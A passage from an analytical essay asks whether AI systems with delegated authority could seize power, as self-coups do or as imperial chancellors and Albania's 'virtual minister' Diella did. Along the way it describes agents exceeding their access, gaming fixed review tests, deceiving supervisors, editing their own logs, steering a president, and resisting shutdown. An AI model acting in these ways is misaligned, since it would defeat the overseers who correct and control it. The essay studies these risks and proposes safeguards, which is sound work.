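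Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and says the comparison fails in many places. One is probably how easily officials and AI systems can produce reasons for what they do. An official who invents a justification has to keep it consistent with what colleagues saw, and one of them may expose it. An AI system can produce a plausible justification for almost any order in seconds, so a reviewer who checks only that reasons exist learns very little. The comparison holds only if inspection methods work, including on systems more capable than today's.

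Peterson (2026) identifies a different weakness in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. To use AI in public administration, a government has to turn vague legal standards into fixed tests that pass or flag each decision. In the paper's formal model, these tests make blatant violations easier to catch. But they also stay the same from case to case, so an insider can revise a decision and resubmit it until it passes. Once the tests have deterred blatant violations, reforms that make review both more auditable and more standardized can increase the danger, because they make it easier to learn what will pass.

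The insider in Peterson's model is a later government with autocratic aims, so he describes executive aggrandizement by humans, with AI as the instrument. That fits the borrowed-authority view well enough. But an agent that submits thousands of orders a month would have even more chances to learn where the boundary lies, and it wouldn't need a plan to do so. If orders of $9,900 go through and orders of $10,100 come back with questions, an agent that adjusts to what works will start placing many orders for $9,900.

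### When a system goes beyond its grant

So far the argument has assumed that what somebody granted is a good guide to what a system does. This is its weakest premise.

Sometimes there is hardly any grant of authority. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures mislead, because most of the use is mundane. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, only about 12 percent of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. These figures are old for this field and measure different things, so we can't tell from them how much doctors rely on AI. But when an official pastes a file into a chatbot and follows its advice, nobody has defined the scope of the chatbot's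 authority, and the ministry may have no record to check.

The chain of delegation between a named person and an AI system can also get long. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, study arrangements in which one AI agent supervises others, assigns them subtasks and combines the results. Each lower agent sees things the supervisor doesn't. This does no harm while they all report truthfully, but the paper cites recent evidence that agents sometimes deceive. The official at the top made only the first delegation and may not know how many others followed.

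A clear grant of authority doesn't guarantee much either. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public learned of it in September.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that incidents like this are an argument for better access controls, and they would be right. But the claim that an AI system has only temporary, borrowed authority then has to rest on what the system can actually access, rather than on what it is permitted to access. If it can access more than it is permitted to, its permissions only describe the limits its principal hoped for.

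Defenders of the borrowed-authority view have a better reply: an overstep isn't a seizure of power. Even in the loosened version of the self-coup pattern, the unauthorized step has to disable someone entitled to check the system or withdraw its authority, and the system's power has to last or grow as a result. Opening a file meets neither condition. Officials often exceed their powers, and usually somebody complains and a court or a manager reverses the decision.

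Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and say that it exists at different levels. People can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. The ministry might lose control of one week's orders but keep control of the budget, the contracts and the decision to use an agent at all. Fujimori's move was a coup because it took control at the highest level, where Congress and the courts could have corrected everything else.

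The reply shows that oversteps are common and that a seizure involves something more. But every seizure begins with an overstep, so a system that oversteps easily has already met the first condition for one. The danger of a seizure then depends on whether the system can also interfere with the people and records that would correct it. An agent that can open the wrong supplier's file is only a nuisance, but if the same carelessness about access lets it edit its own logs, the ministry can no longer tell whether it is dealing with an overstep or a seizure.

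Chin, Chiodo and colleagues also observe that humans can lose control without an AI gaining any. If the medicine-buying agent fails badly in January, the hospitals run out of antibiotics and the ministry can't achieve its goal, yet no one has taken power. A principal worried only about coups could miss this kind of failure.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. All three can erode even if the system never exceeds its authority. A ministry that no longer employs anyone who knows how to buy medicines could still legally end its AI agent's authority to buy them, but it would then run out of medicines.

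## The view that powerful ministers and advisers are the better comparison

On this view, an AI system with delegated authority is more like a minister who governs in the ruler's name than a president who closes Congress. A ministry that can no longer do without its AI agent still has its authority but has lost much of its power, as has often happened to rulers who relied on their officials.

The usual explanation is that the minister knows more. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) draws on principal-agent research in which an agent with far more expertise than its principal becomes hard to monitor or override, and can end up with power over the principal.

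Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, draws the comparison from imperial China. He separates *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the working capacity to govern. Emperors always had the right to decide, but none could read every report from such a large territory, so the capacity to govern tended to move to the intermediaries who controlled which information and options reached them. Niu thinks the same thing happens when AI systems find and rank documents and draft the decisions that officials sign.

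### Three ways to govern in an emperor's name

In 207 BC Zhao Gao, chancellor to the Second Emperor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked whether the chancellor was mistaken. Some officials kept quiet, some said it was a horse to please Zhao Gao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. The test had shown him who would support an obvious lie, and the prosecutions taught the rest of the court that contradicting him was dangerous. The emperor could still give orders, but few people at court would now tell him anything Zhao Gao didn't want him to hear.

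Niu compares this case to the way developers train AI models on human approval. People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds of answers they rate highly, so if raters like confidence and agreement, the model learns to be confident and agreeable. Niu cites research in which language models agreed with users' stated views even when those views were wrong. A minister who asks a model whether her favourite supplier is reliable might get a yes because of how she phrased the question.

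The story does not match AI flattery very well, because the emperor was right about the deer. A flattering assistant would have agreed with him, but the courtiers contradicted him because they feared someone else more. Niu also describes a closer counterpart, in which an official who overrides an AI system and gets it wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows the system and gets it wrong can blame the system. Like the courtiers, such officials have a reason to go along with an answer they know is wrong.

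After the An Lushan rebellion of the mid-eighth century, the Tang emperors needed to get military orders to regional commanders faster than the civil service could manage. They gave the job to palace eunuchs, who became the Commissioners for Privy Affairs. The commissioners started as messengers and gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. In Niu's example, a report of a famine reaches the emperor after he has approved a military campaign. Nobody has falsified anything, but he made the decision without taking the famine into account.

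Many AI assistants have a similar step, in which they search a database for relevant documents before answering. The software turns each document into a list of numbers, measures how close it is to the question, and passes the closest few to the language model, which writes the answer. Suppose a health ministry's assistant passes on ten documents about a supplier, and a hospital's complaint ranks eleventh. The minister reads a fluent summary that omits the complaint and has no way to tell that the complaint exists. Niu recommends that these systems record what they excluded and why. An auditor could then discover that complaints repeatedly rank just below the cutoff.

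The Ming dynasty's Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for himself, which left the throne with more paperwork than one person could handle. His successors came to rely on Grand Secretaries, who read each incoming document and attached a slip with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write his own, but writing his own took far more work. Niu quotes the dynasty's official history: "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

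Officials who use language models are in the emperor's position. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, American lawyers filed a brief citing precedents ChatGPT had invented. Niu says this happened partly because checking a polished draft takes much longer than accepting it. Better models don't solve the problem, because it makes sense to check a system less if it is rarely wrong.

But the other side did catch the invented precedents, because it had a reason to look them up. The ministry can arrange for similar scrutiny without checking every draft. An official who receives 300 drafts in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Suppose that three of the 300 unfairly favour one supplier, and that a second official checks 24 drafts chosen at random, spending 20 minutes on each. She has about a 22 percent chance of finding at least one bad draft on any given day, and about a 92 percent chance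 over ten working days. This assumes that she recognizes any bad draft she checks, which is harder when the fault is a missing document.

Emperors also found ways around their intermediaries. In the late seventeenth century, under the next dynasty, the Kangxi Emperor let selected officials send him secret reports that bypassed the Grand Secretariat. Niu likewise treats the trap as a strong tendency that institutions can resist. His other proposals include compulsory delays before important approvals and a written counter-argument for each major recommendation.

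### Niu's statistical test

If intermediaries absorb errors before the public hears of them, governments that do more of their business digitally should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu tests this with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. He takes the failures from the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents from public sources. He measures digitization with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates governments' online public services. He also tests whether a country's level of education and skills predicts the growth of its AI workforce.

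Each explanatory variable comes from the year before the outcome. The models compare each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as their legal systems, can't produce the result. They also allow for a steady trend over the years.

| Outcome | Explanatory variable | Estimate (standard error) | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers with AI skills (log) | Education and skills | 0.492 (0.261) | 80 |
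| Any recorded AI incident that year, linear model | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 |
| Any recorded AI incident that year, logit model | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 |
| Incidents per million people (log) | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 |

The UN index runs from 0 to 1, so the second row means that when a country's online services score rises by 0.1, its chance of having any recorded AI incident the following year falls by about 10 percentage points. That result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The logit result is, but it uses only six countries, because the other four had an incident either every year or never. The online services score doesn't predict how many incidents a country has per person. The UN publishes its index every two years, so about half of the annual scores can't be new measurements.

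Even a much stronger result wouldn't show that power had moved, because none of the variables measures who makes decisions or how much officials rely on AI. A country can score well by letting people file taxes online even if human officials decide every case. The incident database also covers failures by private companies, which have little to do with how a government runs its offices. The data would look the same if digitized governments were simply safer, as Niu acknowledges. His description of the exercise as a "plausibility probe" is about right.

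He cites two scandals to show that a system with no known problems may still be doing harm. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically demanded repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Both systems ran for years before official inquiries exposed the damage, which supports his point. But ministers in both countries wanted tough enforcement and the software carried out their policy, so neither case shows a system governing in place of a minister.

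### Working through a president

The intermediaries Niu describes gain power through routine paperwork, but an AI system that wanted power for itself might go straight to the person who already has it.

To build its own power base, an AI system would need weapons, money and supporters, and people would probably notice it collecting them. A sitting president already commands the army, and officials obey him partly because they expect other officials to do so. If the system could persuade or steer him, it could get more computing power and have rival systems shut down through orders that look lawful. The president might not know he was serving the system's purposes, and outsiders might see only a president strengthening his position during a crisis, which presidents also do without AI.

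Foreign conquerors have often found it easier to use an existing ruler than to replace him. After 1945 the United States governed occupied Japan through the emperor and the existing bureaucracy. When it dismantled much of the Iraqi state in 2003, chaos followed. But the Americans had already defeated Japan and could have done without the emperor if he had refused to cooperate, while an adviser has no army to use if the president stops listening.

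Zhao Gao is a better precedent. He taught law to the future Second Emperor, then helped put him on the throne in place of the intended heir. Few advisers are that close to a ruler. Presidents also have spouses, party colleagues and rival advisers, and most have to leave office after a few years. As a president's term ended, an AI system would have to win over the next president or persuade the current one to stay on illegally.

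Under the second option, a president would be the visible leader of a self-coup. The self-coup model would then describe the event, and the minister model would describe who was behind it, unless the president could still dismiss the AI system.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how an adviser's influence might grow. The main variable is the fraction of a person's decisions that follow the advice. In each round the adviser can win over some of the decisions the person still makes independently, and some of the existing reliance fades:

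new reliance = (1 − d) × old reliance + h × (1 − old reliance)

Here h is how strongly the advice builds reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades. If h is 0.1 and d is 0, a person who starts out ignoring the adviser follows it in about half of decisions after seven rounds and in 90 percent after 22. If h stays at 0.1 but d is 0.05, that share levels off at two-thirds.

In Oberman's model, an adviser doesn't have to want power to build reliance. An adviser that seeks only approval in each round has a reason to build it if it expects the relationship to last long enough. In one of his examples, the adviser's best strategy is never to build reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but to do so in sessions of sixteen.

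He also examines two safeguards. An external cap on the share of decisions that follow the advice limits how much the person can lose of what she could otherwise guarantee herself. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to make her rely on it. Neither safeguard reverses changes the advice has already caused. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, as a president with several advisers might, so it probably fits a tired official with one assistant better than a head of state.

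### Losing power without anyone taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose influence over the state without a scheming minister. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps more because they depend on citizens to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and to apply the law with some judgement. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the state's revenue, every country might become more like an oil state.

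Governments would have good reasons to accept this. AI administration could be cheaper and more consistent, and a country that refused it might fall behind its rivals. Politicians would then ask AI systems to explain existing law and to advise them on which laws to pass and how to write them. Elections would continue, but their results would have less effect on what the state did. Companies that profited from the change could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, making the change harder for governments to reverse.

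Other papers describe the same outcome but give different causes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes it to institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, while people keep their votes and formal authority. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a single AI system could produce this outcome without any competition. Even if its goal of promoting people's welfare were correctly specified, its best strategy might be to leave them their formal authority while weakening their ability to use it.

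*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AI systems are truthful and do what their operators want, a president or the head of an AI company could ask an assistant whether he was losing control and get an honest answer. Only a few dozen people lead the main governments and AI companies, so they could probably coordinate to stop the loss of control. Ordinary citizens might still lose their influence, but power would then be concentrated among human leaders. The post's rough guess is that a scenario in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

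One answer is that AI systems will mostly serve organizations, whose interests can differ from those of everyone in them, including their leaders. An assistant that works for a ministry and obeys its rules may not help a minister who wants to break up the ministry. It seems plausible that this could stop a minister, but less plausible that it could stop a president.

The critics' point also applies to the minister comparison. Zhao Gao could isolate his emperor because he had his own aims and could punish people who told the truth. If an AI intermediary has no such aims and answers honestly, it may strengthen the ruler. Peterson gives the example of an executive who wants to turn a regulatory agency against his opponents. He would have to persuade many human officers to apply the rules selectively, and any of them might leak the plan. A review process based on a language model would be far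 more obedient.

Following advice isn't the same as losing power either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, doesn't treat deference as disempowering in itself, but examines whether it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with judgements that aren't really their own. A minister who accepts an accurate ranking of suppliers, and would have ranked them the same way with more time, has saved some work without losing power.

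### Ministers who deposed their rulers

Supporters of the comparison sometimes present rule through an emperor as an alternative to a coup. Niu writes that the agent doesn't need to usurp the throne to control the empire. But Zhao Gao later overthrew his emperor. In the account of the deer that Niu quotes, the historian Sima Qian begins by saying that Zhao Gao wanted to revolt but was afraid the officials wouldn't obey him, so he used the deer to test them.

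Soon afterwards Zhao Gao sent soldiers into the palace and forced the emperor to kill himself. According to Sima Qian, he then put on the imperial seal, but none of the officials would accept him as emperor, including those who had called a deer a horse for him. He gave the throne to Ziying, a member of the royal family, who had him killed.

Unlike Zhao Gao, Wang Mang succeeded in taking the throne. He was the nephew of an empress dowager, and in 1 BC he became regent for a boy emperor of the Han dynasty. When the boy died in AD 6, Wang chose an infant as heir and governed as acting emperor. In AD 9 he declared his own dynasty. He had prepared for this with titles, petitions and favourable omens, so that each step looked like a small extension of the previous one. He reigned until rebels killed him in AD 23. His rise looks more like executive aggrandizement than a self-coup, although he never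 held an elected office.

The Tang and Ming cases suggest that an intermediary's survival once a ruler turns against him depends on whether he has an army that will fight for him. The Tang eunuchs commanded the palace army. When Emperor Wenzong and a few officials tried to kill the leading eunuchs in 835, the eunuchs discovered the plot, seized the emperor and killed more than a thousand people. Under the Ming, the eunuch Wei Zhongxian dominated the court in the 1620s through his influence over a weak emperor. His allies ran the secret police, but he had no army that would fight for him. A new emperor took the throne in 1627 and exiled him, and Wei killed himself within three months of the accession.

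These episodes fit the view that control of documents is enough to govern through a ruler, but that a minister needs soldiers or broad acceptance to survive the ruler's opposition. They are too few to establish a rule, and all of these men had other advantages and enemies. An AI system that only drafts and ranks would be in Wei's position. If it also ran the security forces, its position would be closer to that of the Tang eunuchs, and it could move much more easily from governing through a ruler to replacing him.

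### No visible break

A self-coup has a date and usually an act that people can oppose. South Korea's legislators could defeat Yoon because he had issued a decree that they could vote against. Under the minister model, working power moves to an intermediary, and there may be no decree to vote against or illegal act to challenge in court. For example, the ministry's assistant passes on ten documents because someone once chose that number, a choice that nobody would protest in the street.

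The warning signs would differ too. Missing audit records or a locked administrator account could point to a self-coup, while the signs of an AI chancellor would include officials signing many drafts quickly and without changes, and bad news no longer reaching the minister except through the AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the absence of resistance in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and in a similar one, is unrealistic. The only feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse, but real societies argue about new technologies, organize against them and change their minds. He expects major social conflict, possibly before the technology is very advanced, because people will react to what they think is coming.

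Chinese history partly supports him. Zhai Yi, a provincial governor, raised an army against Wang Mang in AD 7, two years before Wang took the throne for himself. Wenzong's officials tried to get rid of the eunuchs. Both attempts failed, but people noticed what was happening and found a moment to act. It would be more accurate to say that the minister model predicts many small moments when people could resist, none of them an obvious time to do so.

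*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the related point that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with help from AI. Whether they use that time depends on who feels the harm. The Dutch and Australian schemes sent demands for money to people who knew they had done nothing wrong, and stopping the schemes still took years. When a complaint about bad medicine ranks eleventh, the patients may never learn why their medicine was bad, and the minister who could have acted on the complaint doesn't know she missed it.

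## Electoral mandate and legal office

Unlike an AI system with delegated authority, an elected incumbent has a mandate from voters and an office that the law defines and protects. How much this difference weakens the comparison depends on how the mandate and office help a leader during a self-coup, and on whether an AI system could get the same help another way.

### What voters and the law give an incumbent

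An electoral mandate helps a president most in a conflict with the legislature. The political scientist Juan Linz argued in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990) that a presidential system has two elected powers, each with a claim to represent the people, and no democratic principle for choosing between them. A president who closes the legislature can therefore say that he is one elected authority correcting another. Fujimori made roughly this argument when he set "the people and the government" against the party leaders.

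Such a claim gives people a reason to accept the move, but doesn't make them accept it, and dictators have often managed without one.

The office gives more practical help than the mandate. Because a president serves a fixed term, his opponents can't remove him just for losing support, and impeachment is usually slow and difficult. Many constitutions also protect a sitting president from prosecution. South Korea's does, except for insurrection and treason, which is why prosecutors could indict Yoon in January 2025 while he was still formally president. The same constitution gives the president the power to declare martial law, but requires him to lift it if a majority of legislators asks.

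Subordinates have legal reasons to obey as well. American military law, for example, presumes that a superior's order is lawful, and a soldier who refuses does so at his own risk unless the order is plainly criminal. Most orders in a self-coup are not plainly criminal to the person who receives them. A captain ordered to guard the legislature's doors may not know that the legislators are supposed to be meeting inside.

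A fixed term also constrains the incumbent, and many of the self-coups in the datasets are attempts to stay in office past its end. An AI agent's authority has no end date unless its principal sets one. If a health ministry authorizes its medicine-buying agent "until further notice", it removes a common motive for a self-coup, but it also removes the date by which someone would have to decide whether to renew the agent's authority.

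### When leaving office is dangerous

Some leaders stay in power because they fear what will happen to them if they leave. The best-known data on this come from Archigos, a dataset of political leaders since 1875 compiled by Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza. It records how each leader lost power and whether exile, prison or death followed within about a year. Leaders removed by a coup or revolt were far more likely to suffer one of these fates than leaders who left by the normal rules.

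That pattern gives most leaders a reason to leave on time, but a leader who expects prosecution even after an orderly departure has less to gain from following the rules. Daniel Krcmaric argues in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) that international criminal courts have made this problem worse, because leaders responsible for atrocities can no longer count on a comfortable exile and some fight on instead. He also thinks the threat of prosecution discourages atrocities, so the courts' overall effect isn't obviously bad.

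Fear of prosecution could make a leader much more willing to attempt a self-coup. In the earlier calculation, a leader who stood to gain 1 or lose 4, compared with a quiet retirement, needed a chance of success above 80 percent. Suppose instead that he expects to be prosecuted after leaving office and counts that as a loss of 2. Success then leaves him 3 better off than leaving would, and failure only 2 worse off, so trying is in his interest whenever his chance of success is above 40 percent. The numbers are invented, but a feared prosecution lowers the threshold whatever numbers are used.

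An AI system could be in the same position if it had aims of its own and expected its principals to shut it down or retrain it. The law now offers such a system nothing, and lawyers have begun to argue about whether that should change.

### An agent that is not a person

Under ordinary agency law, a principal can end an agent's authority at any time. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of the US rules, applies this rule even when the principal has promised never to end the authority. The principal may owe damages for breaking the promise, but the authority still ends.

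When the ministry withdraws an agent's authority, it has to tell suppliers, because those who haven't heard may still be able to hold it to the agent's orders. A principal also can't freely withdraw a power that protects someone else's property or a debt owed to them, such as a lender's power to sell the borrower's collateral. An AI system can't benefit from this rule because it can't own property or be anyone's creditor.

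An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement* reserves that term for persons and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A human buyer whom the ministry dismissed could sue for unpaid wages or challenge the dismissal as unfair, but a program has no standing to do either.

In the US, Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that explicitly deny legal personhood to AI, along with such things as animals and inanimate objects. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognize such personhood.

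The law therefore looks for a human or a company behind the system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Law at the Speed of AI*, but they think the responsible person will often be much harder to find. The technical systems that identify AI agents can show that an agent exists and that its software had permission to act, but not whose legal authority it acted under or whether that person had the power to grant it. The paper proposes a register that would tie each AI system to at least one identified legal person and check the system's actions against legal terms as it takes them.

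An AI system has no legal status, so before a seizure of power it can't invoke a term of office, an immunity or a right to a hearing, as an elected incumbent might. Afterwards, it can't do what Fujimori did with his new constitution and turn the result into law in its own name. An AI system that had disabled its overseers would still need a person to sign decrees for it, and that person might not cooperate.

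But legal status and power don't always go together. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies. They say this describes what the systems do and doesn't make them persons. They also argue that US rules on delegation, giving reasons and judicial review all presuppose human officials. If so, a system with real influence but no office may escape checks that would apply to an official. Albania provides an example.

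### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet that would help award public contracts. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

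President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree on 12 September and the cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. Both decrees made Rama, as prime minister, legally responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described this as the creation of a virtual ministry led by an AI minister, but Diella was not among the cabinet's 16 members.

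On 18 September the government played a video of Diella in parliament. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes Rama as saying he was introducing it because the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities. In the video, the avatar complained that people had called it unconstitutional and replied, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional."

According to DW, the opposition objected that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, someone who can deliberate, vote and take the blame. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens in a way no algorithm can be.

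In practice, Diella has done little for anyone to be accountable for. IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW a month after the announcement that it was "just a chatbot". Four months later, Shehu still found no public evidence that it made decisions (*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) describes a "minister" with no staff, building or budget of its own. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network in September 2026 that the project was still in development. Officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

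The face is that of the actor Anila Bisha. She says she agreed in December 2024 to let the government use her image and voice for the portal's chatbot for one year. She is suing for €1 million. She told Shehu that she sometimes worried about what her double would say.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any law provided for.

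The Court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) prints the Court's announcement, which covers three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees.

- The Court can strike down general rules that conflict with the constitution. It held that these provisions applied only to Rama and so weren't general rules.
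- The Court can settle disputes between branches of government about their powers. It held that the 39 members couldn't bring one, because nobody had taken a power away from them.
- The Court can review whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. It held that there was no office-holder to review.

The Court's reasons, published on 9 November, explain the third point. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), a news article that quotes them at length, reports that the Court described the virtual minister as an AI program with no legal capacity or rights of its own. The rules on eligibility and conflicts of interest therefore didn't apply to it.

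Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), another Albanian report, they thought the Court should have decided the substance of the case, because a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility. They considered presenting Diella as a minister more than a matter of image.

The majority and the dissenters agreed that a program can't be a minister. The majority saw this as a reason to leave the decrees in force, while the dissenters thought the decrees should be struck down because of it. Rama's government can therefore still call Diella a minister.

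The majority did set limits, which Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarizes. Using AI can't create, extend or transfer a public power. Whoever holds the power by law remains responsible for what the AI does with it, and can't use the technology as an excuse. A public body that uses AI needs a clear legal basis and human oversight, and must be able to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data.

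These rules are sensible, and they put the borrowed-authority view into constitutional law. But the Court had no working system to examine, and it described Diella as the government intends it to be, a tool for processing procurement data more quickly. If Diella one day ranks bids and an official approves the top one each time, the official will still hold the legal power. The Court's principle would make clear who was to blame, but not who was really choosing the winners.

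### A human minister in the same government

While Diella's case was pending, the Court dealt with another about a human minister, Belinda Balluku, who was deputy prime minister and minister of infrastructure and energy. In November 2025 Albania's special court against corruption suspended her from her duties. Alfapress' *The “Balluku” case and the constitutional doubts about a decision without precedent* describes the charge as violating the equality of bidders in two public tenders, for a tunnel and a section of ring road. Diella is also supposed to prevent unfair tenders.

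The special court considered the suspension automatic. In its view, parliament didn't need to vote on it, because Balluku kept her seat in parliament and lost only the use of her ministerial office. Rama's government replied that ministers have the same immunity as members of parliament, and that the suspension interfered with the bodies that appoint ministers and created an "institutional vacuum".

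Rama took the dispute to the Constitutional Court, which voted five to three on 12 December to let Balluku return to work while it considered the case (Albanian Daily News, *CC Reinstates Belinda Balluku as Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Infrastructure*, 2025). The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 8* (2026), dated 6 February, rejected Rama's application and lifted the stay on Balluku's suspension. According to Tirana Times (2026), this effectively restored the suspension, and prosecutors were then waiting for parliament to vote on her immunity.

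A human minister facing criminal charges stayed in office eight more weeks because the law protected her position enough that her removal could be contested. Diella has no comparable protection from Rama, who could switch it off at any time without consulting a judge.

Diella is much better protected from everyone else than from Rama. The opposition could not get the Court to rule on whether Diella may be a minister, partly because it does not hold that office. Rama's office, backed by a parliamentary majority, shields Diella for as long as he wants to keep it. An AI system can therefore benefit from an elected leader's mandate without having one of its own, but only while the leader agrees.

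This makes the self-coup model more apt when an elected leader controls the AI system. Suppose that a prime minister uses a procurement system to steer contracts to his allies, and that a court orders him to stop. The system's lack of office won't help the court if the officials who run the system take orders from the prime minister. That would be a self-coup, or aggrandizement, by the prime minister. The system would gain power of its own only if he also lost the ability to stop it.

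### Other formal seats

Organizations outside Albania have also offered AI systems titles. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that a system called SKAI would join its board as a voting member. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, made a similar announcement about an algorithm it used to assess biotechnology companies, though Hong Kong law didn't recognize the algorithm as a director.

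SKAI's vote gives it more formal power than Diella has, but the other directors can outvote it, and the Kazakh government is the fund's only shareholder. Other legal systems wouldn't allow the arrangement. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person.

An AI system's delegated authority could become hard to take back if it were written into law. If a statute made public contracts invalid without the approval of a named AI system, a minister who distrusted the system would need a majority in parliament to change the law before she could stop using it. Companies that were winning contracts might lobby against the change. Legislatures have given human regulators this kind of protection for a good reason, to keep ministers from interfering with them. Giving it to an AI system would make the system's position much more like a legal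 office, and a self-coup by the system would be easier to imagine.

### Neutrality as a substitute for votes

An AI system can't win an election, but its supporters might say it doesn't need to, because it is fair and competent. In a recorded speech quoted by ABC Color, the Diella avatar claimed to have no personal ambitions or interests and promised decisions free of favouritism, nepotism and corruption. This is a claim to rule better than elected people do, and it could be persuasive in a country tired of corrupt politicians. It also resembles the argument Fujimori used against the parties in Congress.

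In a 2021 survey of 11 countries by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain, about 51 percent of European respondents favoured reducing the number of national legislators and giving the seats to an AI with access to respondents' data. Clear majorities in Britain and the United States were against it.

That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the question combined having fewer politicians, which is popular in many countries, and having an AI in their place. The poll is also dated, since it predates ChatGPT. Supporting some seats for an algorithm, in a parliament that could presumably abolish those seats, is very different from wanting an AI system to stay in power after a legislature has told it to leave.

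Diella's reputation also depends on the people who run it. In December 2025 a court put senior officials of AKSHI, the state agency that runs Diella, under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of rigging tenders in return for bribes, and the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme. But Ilir Kristaqi, a digital specialist in Tirana, made the reasonable point to the news agency EFE that an AI is only as reliable as the people who manage it.

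An electoral mandate can survive poor performance. A president can disappoint the voters who elected him for years and still hold office until the next election. An AI system whose only claim to authority is that it performs well loses that claim when it performs badly, provided that people find out.

Rama seems to have noticed that trust needs to be backed by checks. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* covers his announcement of a second procurement system, which will work alongside Diella. He said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, and hoped that in time people would believe the winners had deserved to win. That trust would give the system something like a mandate, but it would also lead many people to stop checking the system's decisions.

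### Would legal rights make a seizure less likely?

The laws in Idaho and Utah assume that keeping AI systems out of the legal order is the safe choice. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue the opposite in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They are concerned with capable future systems that pursue goals of their own that differ from ours. Such a system would have no lawful way to protect what it wants. Its owners could delete it or change its goals at any time, so it would have good reason to resist them first. The owners could foresee this, which would give them good reason to act before it does.

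This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to open conflict. Suppose that peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. If the other side is peaceful, attacking gets 4 instead of 3. If the other side attacks, fighting back gets 1 instead of 0. So both attack, and each gets 1.

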